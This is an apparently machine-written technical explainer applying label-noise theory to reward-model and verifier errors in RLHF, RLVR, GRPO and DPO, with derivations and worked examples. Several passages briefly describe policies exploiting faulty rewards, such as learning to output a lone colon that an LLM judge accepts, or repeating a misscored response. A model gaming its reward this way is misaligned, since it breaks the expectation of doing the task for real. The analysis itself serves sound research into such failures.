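# Reward model errors as label noise: what noisy-label theory predicts for reinforcement learning from feedback

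## How feedback training works and where its errors come from

Developers of large language models usually finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a score, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. The score, or reward, comes either from a second model that imitates human judgements or from an automatic check such as a set of unit tests, and both make mistakes. Classification researchers have long studied a similar problem called label noise, in which some training examples have the wrong label, and several research groups now apply the theory they developed to rewards.

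A reward that is wrong, say, 20% of the time can slow training, stop it short of the accuracy that a correct reward would give, or push the model in the wrong direction. The error rate alone does little to predict which will happen, because the effect also depends on which responses receive the wrong score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checks. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they also lowered final accuracy where the training budget was fixed or where a penalty held the model close to its starting point. When the model could learn to trigger wrong acceptances, training sometimes stalled or accuracy collapsed, even if those errors were rare at first.

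### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI set out the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) so that its responses scored well on the reward model.

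The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between comparisons and scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), the score the response deserves under the designer's intention, and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r*(x, y₁) / [exp r*(x, y₁) + exp r*(x, y₂)] = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. To fit a reward model r, developers minimize the average over all labelled pairs of

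−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The formula allows for some labels that look wrong. When two responses' scores differ by about 1.4, an annotator who follows the formula exactly still picks the worse response in one comparison out of five. A reward model can recover the right scores from such labels, given enough of them, because the loss is based on this pattern of choices. The harmful reversals are those that don't fit the pattern, for example when an annotator makes mistakes on easy pairs as often as on hard ones.

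Once the reward model is in place, the policy π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves the variety of the responses, and it keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason concedes that the reward model has errors, and that they grow worse with distance from the data.

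The same paper shows that the reward can be written in terms of the policy that maximizes this objective, as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

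In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check a response instead of asking people to judge it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a named stage of training, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach popular. A verifier sets the reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without any human demonstrations of reasoning. For mathematics problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, the verifier ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them.

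Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns the verdicts into updates. The algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the scores still came from a learned reward model. It samples a group of n responses to the same prompt (64 in that work, 16 in DeepSeek-R1) and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ).

The update raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one. A limit applies to how much a single update may gain from changing the probabilities. Suppose the verifier accepts 4 of 16 responses. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier gives all 16 the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning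 from Human Feedback* that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Each advantage depends on the whole group, so one error affects every response in it. When a problem is so hard that all 16 responses are wrong, a correct verifier produces no update. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice that of a correct response in the example above. A rare wrong acceptance therefore pushes the policy most strongly on hard problems.

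RLVR also tends to use a weaker KL penalty, or none. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty as their training runs grew longer, partly because verifiers seemed harder to over-optimize than reward models. DeepSeek-R1 kept it, with a coefficient of only 0.001.

### Where errors enter

In RLHF, errors begin with the annotator. A person who misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button records the better response as the rejected one. Annotators can also be consistently biased. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4 responses over GPT-3 responses regardless of quality.

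RLVR uses a reference answer instead of an annotator, and that answer may be wrong or incomplete. If an equation has two solutions and the answer key lists only one, a response that gives the other gets no reward.

Even when the answer key is correct, the checker that compares responses with it can make mistakes. A program that matches strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Some developers use a language model as the judge instead, but Gupta and Joshi cite work in which such judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

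A learned reward model adds its own fitting error, even if every label is right. It learns from a limited number of comparisons and may learn to reward a feature that merely tends to accompany the preferred responses. For example, if the chosen responses are mostly the longer ones, the reward model may come to reward length itself. When DeepSeek built the preference data for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, it made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset.

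### Kinds of error

For a verifier, both the true reward r* and the observed reward r (the score the verifier actually gives) are 0 or 1. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Their rates are

ρ₊ = P(r = 1 | r* = 0) and ρ₋ = P(r = 0 | r* = 1).

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel: the true reward goes in, and a version that may have flipped comes out. On average the observed reward is then

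E[r | r*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*.

The quantity in brackets is Youden's J, the average reward of a correct response minus that of a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong responses receive more reward on average than correct ones.

Verifiers with the same overall error rate can have different values of J. Suppose a policy answers 80% of questions correctly. A verifier that accepts every answer is wrong 20% of the time and has a J of 0. A verifier that misjudges each answer with probability 0.2, whether the answer is right or wrong, has the same error rate but a J of 0.6.

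Label-noise theory classifies errors by what the probability of a flip depends on. Under symmetric noise, every label is equally likely to flip. Under class-conditional noise, the probability depends only on the true label, so ρ₊ and ρ₋ may differ, but every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability varies with the particular example. Researchers can impose the simpler kinds deliberately. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trains a policy to write Python programs using an artificially noisy checker, with a noise-free run (J = 1) as the baseline. The errors of real checkers often depend on the format or wording of a response, which makes them instance-dependent. Errors that depend on such properties of the response or prompt are also called systematic.

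Errors can also be resampled or persistent. A resampled error is drawn afresh each time the verifier scores a response, while a persistent error recurs whenever the same response is scored. Repeated scoring helps only with resampled errors. If a judge errs independently 20% of the time, a majority vote over five verdicts errs about 6% of the time. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker with a persistent error: it accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, so five verdicts from it are no better than one.

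A developer can turn a persistent error into a random one. To build its preference data, DeepSeek asked a language model to compare each pair of responses four times, shuffled which response came first, and averaged the results. If the model favours the response shown first, a fixed order would produce a persistent error. With a random order, the error varies from one query to the next, and averaging reduces it.

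The invented example below has ten responses to a question whose answer key contains "1/2". A string matcher scores each response, and a language-model judge scores each one twice.

| Response | Final answer | True reward r* | Matcher | Judge, first pass | Judge, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
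| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | a lone colon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matcher and the judge are each wrong on two responses in ten, and each has J = 0.6. The matcher has a false negative rate of 0.4 and no false positives. Its errors depend on the form of the answer, because it rejects every "0.5" and no "1/2", and it will do the same on a second pass. They are therefore not class-conditional noise, though the error rates alone would be consistent with it. The judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 0.2, which is consistent with symmetric noise. Its false negative moves from response 2 to response 3 between passes, so that error is resampled, but its false positive, accepting the colon, occurs both times.

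With the true rewards, GRPO would give every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. With the matcher's verdicts, responses 4 and 5 get −0.65, the same as the wrong answers, and the policy can avoid the penalty by writing fractions. With the judge's first pass, the colon gets +1, the same as a correct solution. The policy can exploit this error if it produces colons often enough for the reward to reinforce them. The rates and J are the same whether or not that happens.

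### Errors and honest disagreement

All of these definitions assume that a response has one true reward. Even in mathematics, the designer has to choose what counts as success. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning, and a success if only the answer counts. The assumption is much stronger for preferences. El Mansouri and colleagues assume a single fixed reward that perfectly reflects human preference, but two careful people may want different things from a response, and each label is then right for the person who gave it.

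*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views involved cannot all be valid. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if it results from carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface, but not if it results from an ambiguous task or a difference in taste.

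Much of what looks like noise in preference data is variation of this sort. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only the combined labels. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers coded the causes in a sample of divided pairs, allowing more than one cause for each. Verbosity was the most common cause, found in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs respectively, while hallucinations and other errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and it seems reasonable to prefer either of the two answers, one of 356 words and the other of 53.

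Agreement rates alone cannot separate mistakes from differences in preference. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had one right label and each contractor missed it independently with the same probability, that probability would be about 16%. Contractors who never made a mistake would show the same agreement if 16% of people preferred the less popular response in each pair. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes one way to tell the two apart. Annotators in that study labeled whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and later judged the explanations, including their own. A label could then count as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected their own explanation for it.

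Most preference datasets lack such a second look, and the major public ones record either one annotator's choice or a single merged label for each pair. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on merged labels and found that the models favoured one response about as decisively in pairs where annotators disagreed as in pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. A developer who corrects for an assumed 16% flip rate would treat the minority's choices as mistakes and push the scores even further towards the majority's taste.

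## What is proved about learning from wrong labels

In classification, a program learns to assign labels, such as positive or negative, to inputs. Label-noise theory assumes that the inputs are correct but the labels may be wrong. The learner succeeds if it still predicts the right labels for new inputs. A verifier's verdicts fit this description, with the response as the input and acceptance or rejection as the label. Preference data fit it too, with a pair of responses as the input.

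### How much more data random flips require

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved the basic result for symmetric noise. In its model, inputs come from a fixed distribution, and each label flips with the same probability e, which is below one half. The learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, and needs a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. It could discard every rule that disagreed with an example if all labels were right, but with noise it would soon discard the correct rule too. The learner therefore chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

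Consider a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with the recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate e. A rule with an error above ε disagrees more often, by at least ε(1 − 2e). The learner needs enough examples to detect this gap. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows as one over the gap squared. A standard bound on sampling error shows that

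m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2e)²]

examples are enough for the learner to succeed with probability 1 − δ.

Flipping a fraction e of the labels at random therefore multiplies the amount of data a learner needs by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when 20% of labels flip, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information. Below that point, a learner with enough data can reach any accuracy it could have reached with correct labels. This holds only for random flips, and errors that an adversary chooses are much harder to tolerate.

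The result is hard to apply because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long. Angluin and Laird showed that the search is NP-complete even for rules of the form "positive if all of these features are present", so no efficient method is known. Developers instead minimize a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss −log σ(z) used for reward models, where the margin z is the model's score for an example, with the sign reversed if the label is negative. For a pair of responses, the margin is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Once a smooth loss replaces the count of disagreements, random flips can change which model has the lowest loss.

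### Correcting the loss when the error rates are known

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) shows how to correct any bounded loss for class-conditional noise. Let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the labels' false positive and false negative rates. For a given prediction, let ℓ₊ be the loss if the true label is positive and ℓ₋ the loss if it is negative.

The learner cannot compute the right loss for each example, because it does not know which labels flipped. It can, however, use two replacement values, a₊ when the recorded label is positive and a₋ when it is negative, whose average over the flips is right. This requires

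(1 − ρ₋)a₊ + ρ₋a₋ = ℓ₊ for a positive example, and

ρ₊a₊ + (1 − ρ₊)a₋ = ℓ₋ for a negative example.

Solving the two equations gives

a₊ = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₊ − ρ₋ℓ₋] / J and a₋ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₋ − ρ₊ℓ₊] / J,

where J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ is Youden's J.

Take ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.3, so that J = 0.5. The formulas become

a₊ = 1.6ℓ₊ − 0.6ℓ₋ and a₋ = 1.4ℓ₋ − 0.4ℓ₊.

Suppose the model gives an example a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of a positive label. The logistic loss is then 0.13 for a positive label and 2.13 for a negative one. The corrected losses are −1.07 and 2.93. If the example is truly positive, the learner sees a positive label 70% of the time and a negative one 30% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−1.07) + 0.3 × 2.93 = 0.13, which equals the original loss for a positive label.

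Without the correction, unequal error rates shift the model's decisions. If p(x) is the probability that input x is truly positive, the probability that its recorded label is positive is ρ₊ + J·p(x), or 0.2 + 0.5p(x) in the example. This exceeds one half only when p(x) exceeds 0.6, so a model that fits the recorded labels perfectly will classify an input with a 55% chance of being positive as negative. Natarajan and colleagues proved that weighting errors on the two recorded labels differently also works. In the example, the weights are 0.55 for positive labels and 0.45 for negative ones. If the two error rates are equal, the threshold stays at one half without adjustment.

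The corrected loss has the right average, but its individual values vary more. Subtracting the two formulas gives a₊ − a₋ = (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/J, so a flip changes the corrected loss by 1/J times as much as the original loss. In the example, the gap between the two values grows from 2 to 4, and at J = 0.1 it would be 20. The bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved for the trained model contains the same factor of 1/J. For linear models, the estimation error in that bound falls as the inverse square root of the sample size, so the amount of data needed grows as 1/J². With symmetric flips, J equals 1 − 2e, which gives the same factor that Angluin and Laird found.

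Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to many classes. They collect the flip probabilities in a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i has the label j. Their backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. In the example,

T = [0.7 0.3; 0.2 0.8] and T⁻¹ = [1.6 −0.6; −0.4 1.4],

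with rows separated by semicolons. The entries of the inverse are the coefficients found above.

The forward correction changes the prediction rather than the loss. If the model gives a positive label the probability p, the recorded label should be positive with probability q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The loss is −log q when the recorded label is positive and −log(1 − q) when it is negative. On average, this loss is lowest when q equals the true frequency of positive recorded labels at that input. Since T has an inverse, only one value of p produces that q, and that value is the true probability that the correct label is positive. The guarantee is weaker than for the backward correction because it covers only the best possible model and requires a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

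In return, the forward loss varies much less. For the example with a score of 2, q is 0.64, and the forward loss is 0.45 for a positive label and 1.02 for a negative one, compared with −1.07 and 2.93 for the backward loss. The backward loss also has no lower limit, since a model can keep reducing it by becoming more confident on examples whose labels are right. With many classes, T can come close to having no inverse, and the entries of T⁻¹ then become very large. A variance bound in *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) depends on the smallest eigenvalue of T, which for two classes is J. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which reduces the variance but makes the correction slightly wrong.

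Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They changed labels in five classes to a similar class, such as truck to automobile. The table gives the test accuracy of a 32-layer network trained with the true matrix T, from a single run per setting.

| Loss | No added noise | 20% of labels changed in five classes | 60% of labels changed in five classes |
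|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, uncorrected | 90.1% | 89.0% | 53.6% |
| Backward correction | 90.1% | 84.4% | 74.3% |
| Forward correction | 91.2% | 89.9% | 87.6% |

At the lower noise level, the backward correction did worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues suspected that the matrix inversion or a change in the shape of the loss caused this. They doubted a statistical cause because both corrections are optimal with unlimited data, but their training set was finite, so the extra variance may well have contributed.

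Both corrections helped much less with natural errors. On a million clothing images with labels of uneven quality, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.1% with the backward correction and to 69.8% with the forward one. Patrini and colleagues estimated T from 50,000 images with curated labels, so a poor estimate is probably not the main reason for the small gains. Real mistakes depend on the image as well as its class, and neither correction accounts for that.

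### Losses that need no error rates

Some losses resist symmetric flips without any correction. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every margin z. A flip turns z into −z, so the average loss under flips is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z)

= (1 − e)ℓ(z) + e[K − ℓ(z)]

= eK + (1 − 2e)ℓ(z).

The flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, so they don't change which model has the lowest average loss. The argument works for any set of models and any distribution of inputs, and the learner does not need to know e.

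Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that learning with k classes can tolerate any error rate below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten classes. The losses for all k possible labels must add up to a constant, and the label errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes. Learning tolerates these error rates because the right label remains the most common one.

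The proof needs another condition when the error rates are unequal. If the rates are 0.3 for positive examples and 0.2 for negative ones, the noise multiplies a symmetric loss by 0.4 on positive examples and 0.6 on negative ones. The negative examples count for more, so the threshold moves to 0.6, as it did for the uncorrected model above. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that some model fits the correctly labelled data with zero loss, in which case the unequal weighting does not matter.

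The logistic loss is not symmetric, because its values at z and −z add up to 1.4 when z is 0 and to 4.0 when z is 4. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), is symmetric, and so is the loss that counts errors. Neither is convex, so there is no guarantee that training a linear model with them will avoid poor local minima. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, found that the only convex symmetric loss, apart from changes of scale and added constants, is the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z. A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line because ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z), which makes ℓ(z) and K − ℓ(z) both convex. This line has no minimum, so the learner also has to limit the size of the scores.

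Other convex losses can fail badly. Long and Servedio (2010) proved this for convex potentials, which are convex losses that decrease towards zero as the margin grows, such as the logistic loss. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly, but on which training with labels flipped at that rate does no better than guessing.

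The construction has four examples, all positive, with two features each. One is at (1, 0), one is at (0.02, 0.1) and two are at (0.02, −0.02). The first feature alone classifies them all correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped at random and unlimited data, the linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that minimizes the logistic loss has weights of about w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 9.3. The two examples at (0.02, −0.02) each receive a score of about −0.14, so the model gets half the data wrong.

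The example at (1, 0) causes the failure, although the model classifies it correctly. Some of its labels have flipped, and a large w₁ would make the loss on those very high, so w₁ stays small and the scores of the other three examples stay close to zero. Raising w₂ improves the score at (0.02, 0.1) by more than it lowers the scores of the other two, so w₂ grows until the model misclassifies those two. If the labels were all correct, w₁ could grow without limit. The failure also depends on the spacing of the examples. With 0.1 in place of 0.02, and 0.5 in place of 0.1, a model trained with the same loss still classifies all four correctly.

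Van Rooyen and colleagues ran simulations on a version of this dataset. Classifiers trained with the hinge loss, another common convex loss, misclassified 15% of test examples on average when 10% of labels were flipped, and 42% when 40% were flipped. Classifiers trained with the unhinged loss made no errors at either noise level.

Long and Servedio's result covers linear models whose score has no constant term. A model that can give every input its own score avoids the problem even with the logistic loss, because the right label is still the more frequent one at each input. Large neural networks are closer to this case, but symmetric losses make them harder to train. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, the sigmoid loss reached 69.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric flips, while ordinary cross-entropy, which has no such guarantee, reached 86.6%. *L_DMI* (2019) cites a similar finding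 for mean absolute error, another symmetric loss. The slope of the sigmoid loss at a margin of −4 is only 0.018, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss, so an example that the model gets badly wrong has almost no effect on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also makes difficult examples with correct labels hard to learn.

### When some inputs are noisier than others

The results so far assume that all examples with the same true label are equally likely to have that label flipped. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data typically violate this assumption, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

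An average error rate below one half is then no longer enough. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, both truly positive. Input a makes up 10% of the data and its label flips 60% of the time, while input b makes up 90% and its label flips 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the overall error rate. A rule that wrongly classifies input a as negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner will choose the wrong rule however much data it has.

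Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out when the best classifier survives. Suppose the label of input x flips with probability f(x), whether it is truly positive or negative. The probability p̃(x) of a positive recorded label then satisfies

p̃(x) − ½ = [1 − 2f(x)] · [p(x) − ½].

If f(x) is below one half for every input, the two sides always have the same sign, and the best classifier for the recorded labels is also the best for the true ones. A model that comes close to the best on noisy data also comes close on clean data, but its excess error can be up to 1/(1 − 2f) times as large, where f is the highest flip rate of any input. If that rate is 45%, the factor is ten. These results assume a model flexible enough to fit any function, and they can fail for more limited models.

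Persistent errors can violate the condition on f(x). The string matcher that rejects every "0.5" flips the label for that response with probability 1, so more data of the same kind will not help.

One half is the only cut-off that wrong labels don't shift. A developer who wants to keep responses that are at least 80% likely to be correct must set the cut-off on recorded labels at 74% where the flip rate is 10%, and at 56% where it is 40%. The developer therefore needs to know the flip rate for each input.

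Label noise can also change the order of the inputs. This matters more for rewards, because a reward has to rank responses as well as separate good from bad. Suppose one response is correct with probability 0.9 and has a flip rate of 40%, and another is correct with probability 0.7 and has a flip rate of 5%. The verifier will accept the first 58% of the time and the second 68%. Both rates are still above one half, but the response less likely to be correct now ranks higher.

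Menon and colleagues proved that the ranking is preserved if the noise follows the difficulty of the input. Flips must be most frequent where p(x) is near one half and must not become more frequent towards 0 or 1. The flip rates for positive and negative examples may differ, but the rate for positives minus the rate for negatives must not increase with p(x). This is a reasonable model of annotators who make more mistakes on harder questions, but not of a bias towards long or confident answers, which can affect easy questions too.

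### Memorized labels and early stopping

The theorems about corrected and symmetric losses describe the model that minimizes the average loss over the whole distribution. But training minimizes the loss on a finite set of examples, and a large network can fit every label in that set, including the wrong ones. *L_DMI* cites experiments in which deep networks easily memorized completely random labels.

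Corrections do not prevent networks from memorizing wrong labels. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) tracked networks that used the forward correction on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric flips. As training continued, all of them memorized the wrong labels, and their test accuracy fell.

A network tends to fit wrong labels late in training because its early updates mostly reflect patterns that many examples share. Random flips have no pattern in common, so their effects on these updates largely cancel. Once the network fits the correctly labelled examples, they contribute little, so the mislabelled ones dominate the updates and the network learns them individually. With the logistic loss, an example at a margin of −4 affects the update 55 times as strongly as one at +4.

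A developer can therefore stop training before this happens, even if the data used to choose the stopping point contain symmetric flips. By Angluin and Laird's formula, the model that disagrees least with the noisy labels in a large held-out set also has the lowest true error.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) bounds the error on new examples when training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The proof assumes that the network's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are far enough apart and the dataset is large, the error stays near zero for flip rates up to slightly below one half. If the clusters overlap more, the network needs many more examples.

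Early stopping offers little protection against systematic errors. If annotators regularly prefer longer responses, many examples share that pattern, and a network can learn it as early as any other.

### Five assumptions

The guarantees rest on five assumptions, although not every theorem needs all of them.

1. Given the true label, the chance of a flip does not depend on the input. The backward and forward corrections need this. Menon and colleagues relax it, but only for noise that stays below one half at every input or that follows the difficulty of the input.

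2. The distribution of inputs is fixed, and noise changes nothing but the labels. Angluin and Laird note that one of their efficient algorithms depends on this in an essential way. In reinforcement learning the policy writes the responses, so a wrong reward can change which responses the verifier sees next.

3. Each flip is an independent draw. Errors average out over many examples only if they do not occur together, as persistent errors do when a policy repeats a response.

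4. The learner knows the error rates or can work them out from the data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. Symmetric losses avoid it, but only for symmetric flips.

5. Success means a low error rate on the distribution that supplied the training data. By this standard, a reward model that is badly wrong about one response in a million is almost perfect. A policy trained to maximize its scores may go on to produce that response regularly.

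## Training on preferences when some are reversed

A reward model trained on pairs is a classifier, so most results about flipped labels apply directly to reversed preferences. However, the classifier only has to pick the better response, while a policy trained on its scores also depends on how far apart they are.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between their true rewards, and each label then flips with probability e. The dataset records y₁ as the preferred response with probability

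p̃ = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With a flip rate e of 20%, a true preference p of 0.9 appears in the data as p̃ = 0.74. A reward model that matches this recorded frequency gives the two responses a score gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, although the true gap is ln 9 = 2.20. The better response still gets the higher score, because p̃ exceeds one half exactly when p does. But p̃ cannot exceed 1 − e, so the fitted gap cannot exceed ln[(1 − e)/e], which is ln 4, or 1.39, at a flip rate of 20%.

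| True gap | True preference | Recorded preference (20% flips) | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

Small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2e, here 0.6, and large gaps shrink by much more. Because the shrinkage is uneven, the developer can't correct it by lowering the KL coefficient β. That would work if all gaps shrank by the same factor, since the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β) and depends only on the ratio r/β.

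Flipped labels can even make the reward model rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the dataset compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 20% of labels flipped and unlimited data, the fitted gap between A and D is 1.36. The fitted gaps between B and C and between C and D are each 0.99, so the gap between B and D is 1.97, and the reward model ranks B above A although A is better. Adding a small share of direct comparisons between A and B would not change this, because the more frequent comparisons would still carry more weight in the logistic loss.

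Uncertain annotators do less damage than careless ones. Im and Li also consider labels that follow the probability σ(Δ/ω), where a larger ω brings every choice closer to a coin toss. This noise divides every reward gap by ω, so the labels still fit a Bradley-Terry model and the order of the responses doesn't change.

Random flips are also less harmful when the data are symmetric enough. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the features have a Gaussian distribution and the flips do not depend on them, the recorded label depends on the features only through the true reward gap. With unlimited data, a logistic fit then finds weights that are too small but in the right proportions, so the flips shrink the learned reward without changing the ranking.

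### Correcting for a known flip rate

DPO trains the policy on the same loss, with margin

z = β[log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))].

Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for its loss on one labelled pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways to adjust it for a flip rate e. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, spreads the loss over both possible labels:

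(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ez.

Robust DPO, their own proposal, is the backward correction for symmetric flips:

[(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(z) − ez/(1 − 2e).

The right-hand sides, which follow from ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, show that conservative DPO penalizes a large margin and robust DPO rewards one.

Only robust DPO is unbiased, meaning right on average over the flips. For the pair with a true preference of 0.9, it recovers 0.9 from the recorded 0.74. Conservative DPO fits 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.64, as if the labels had flipped a second time. Its advantage is that its loss on a single label is lowest at z = ln[(1 − e)/e], so becoming more certain than that about any one comparison raises the loss. The robust loss has no such minimum, which encourages the policy to memorize wrong labels along with right ones.

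The unbiased loss also varies more. For a pair with margin z, random flips give it a variance of

e(1 − e)z² / (1 − 2e)².

This variance is 1/(1 − 2e)² times the variance of the ordinary DPO loss under the same flips. Chowdhury and colleagues give a variance that stays bounded as e approaches one half, but that is the variance of the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2e.

They also prove what the flips cost in data. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from the normalizing term, robust DPO estimates the parameters from n comparisons with an error of order

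[1/(1 − 2e)] · √(d/n).

It therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with correct labels, the same factor as in classification. The proof assumes that the flip rate is known and that the starting policy produces responses covering all the features. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

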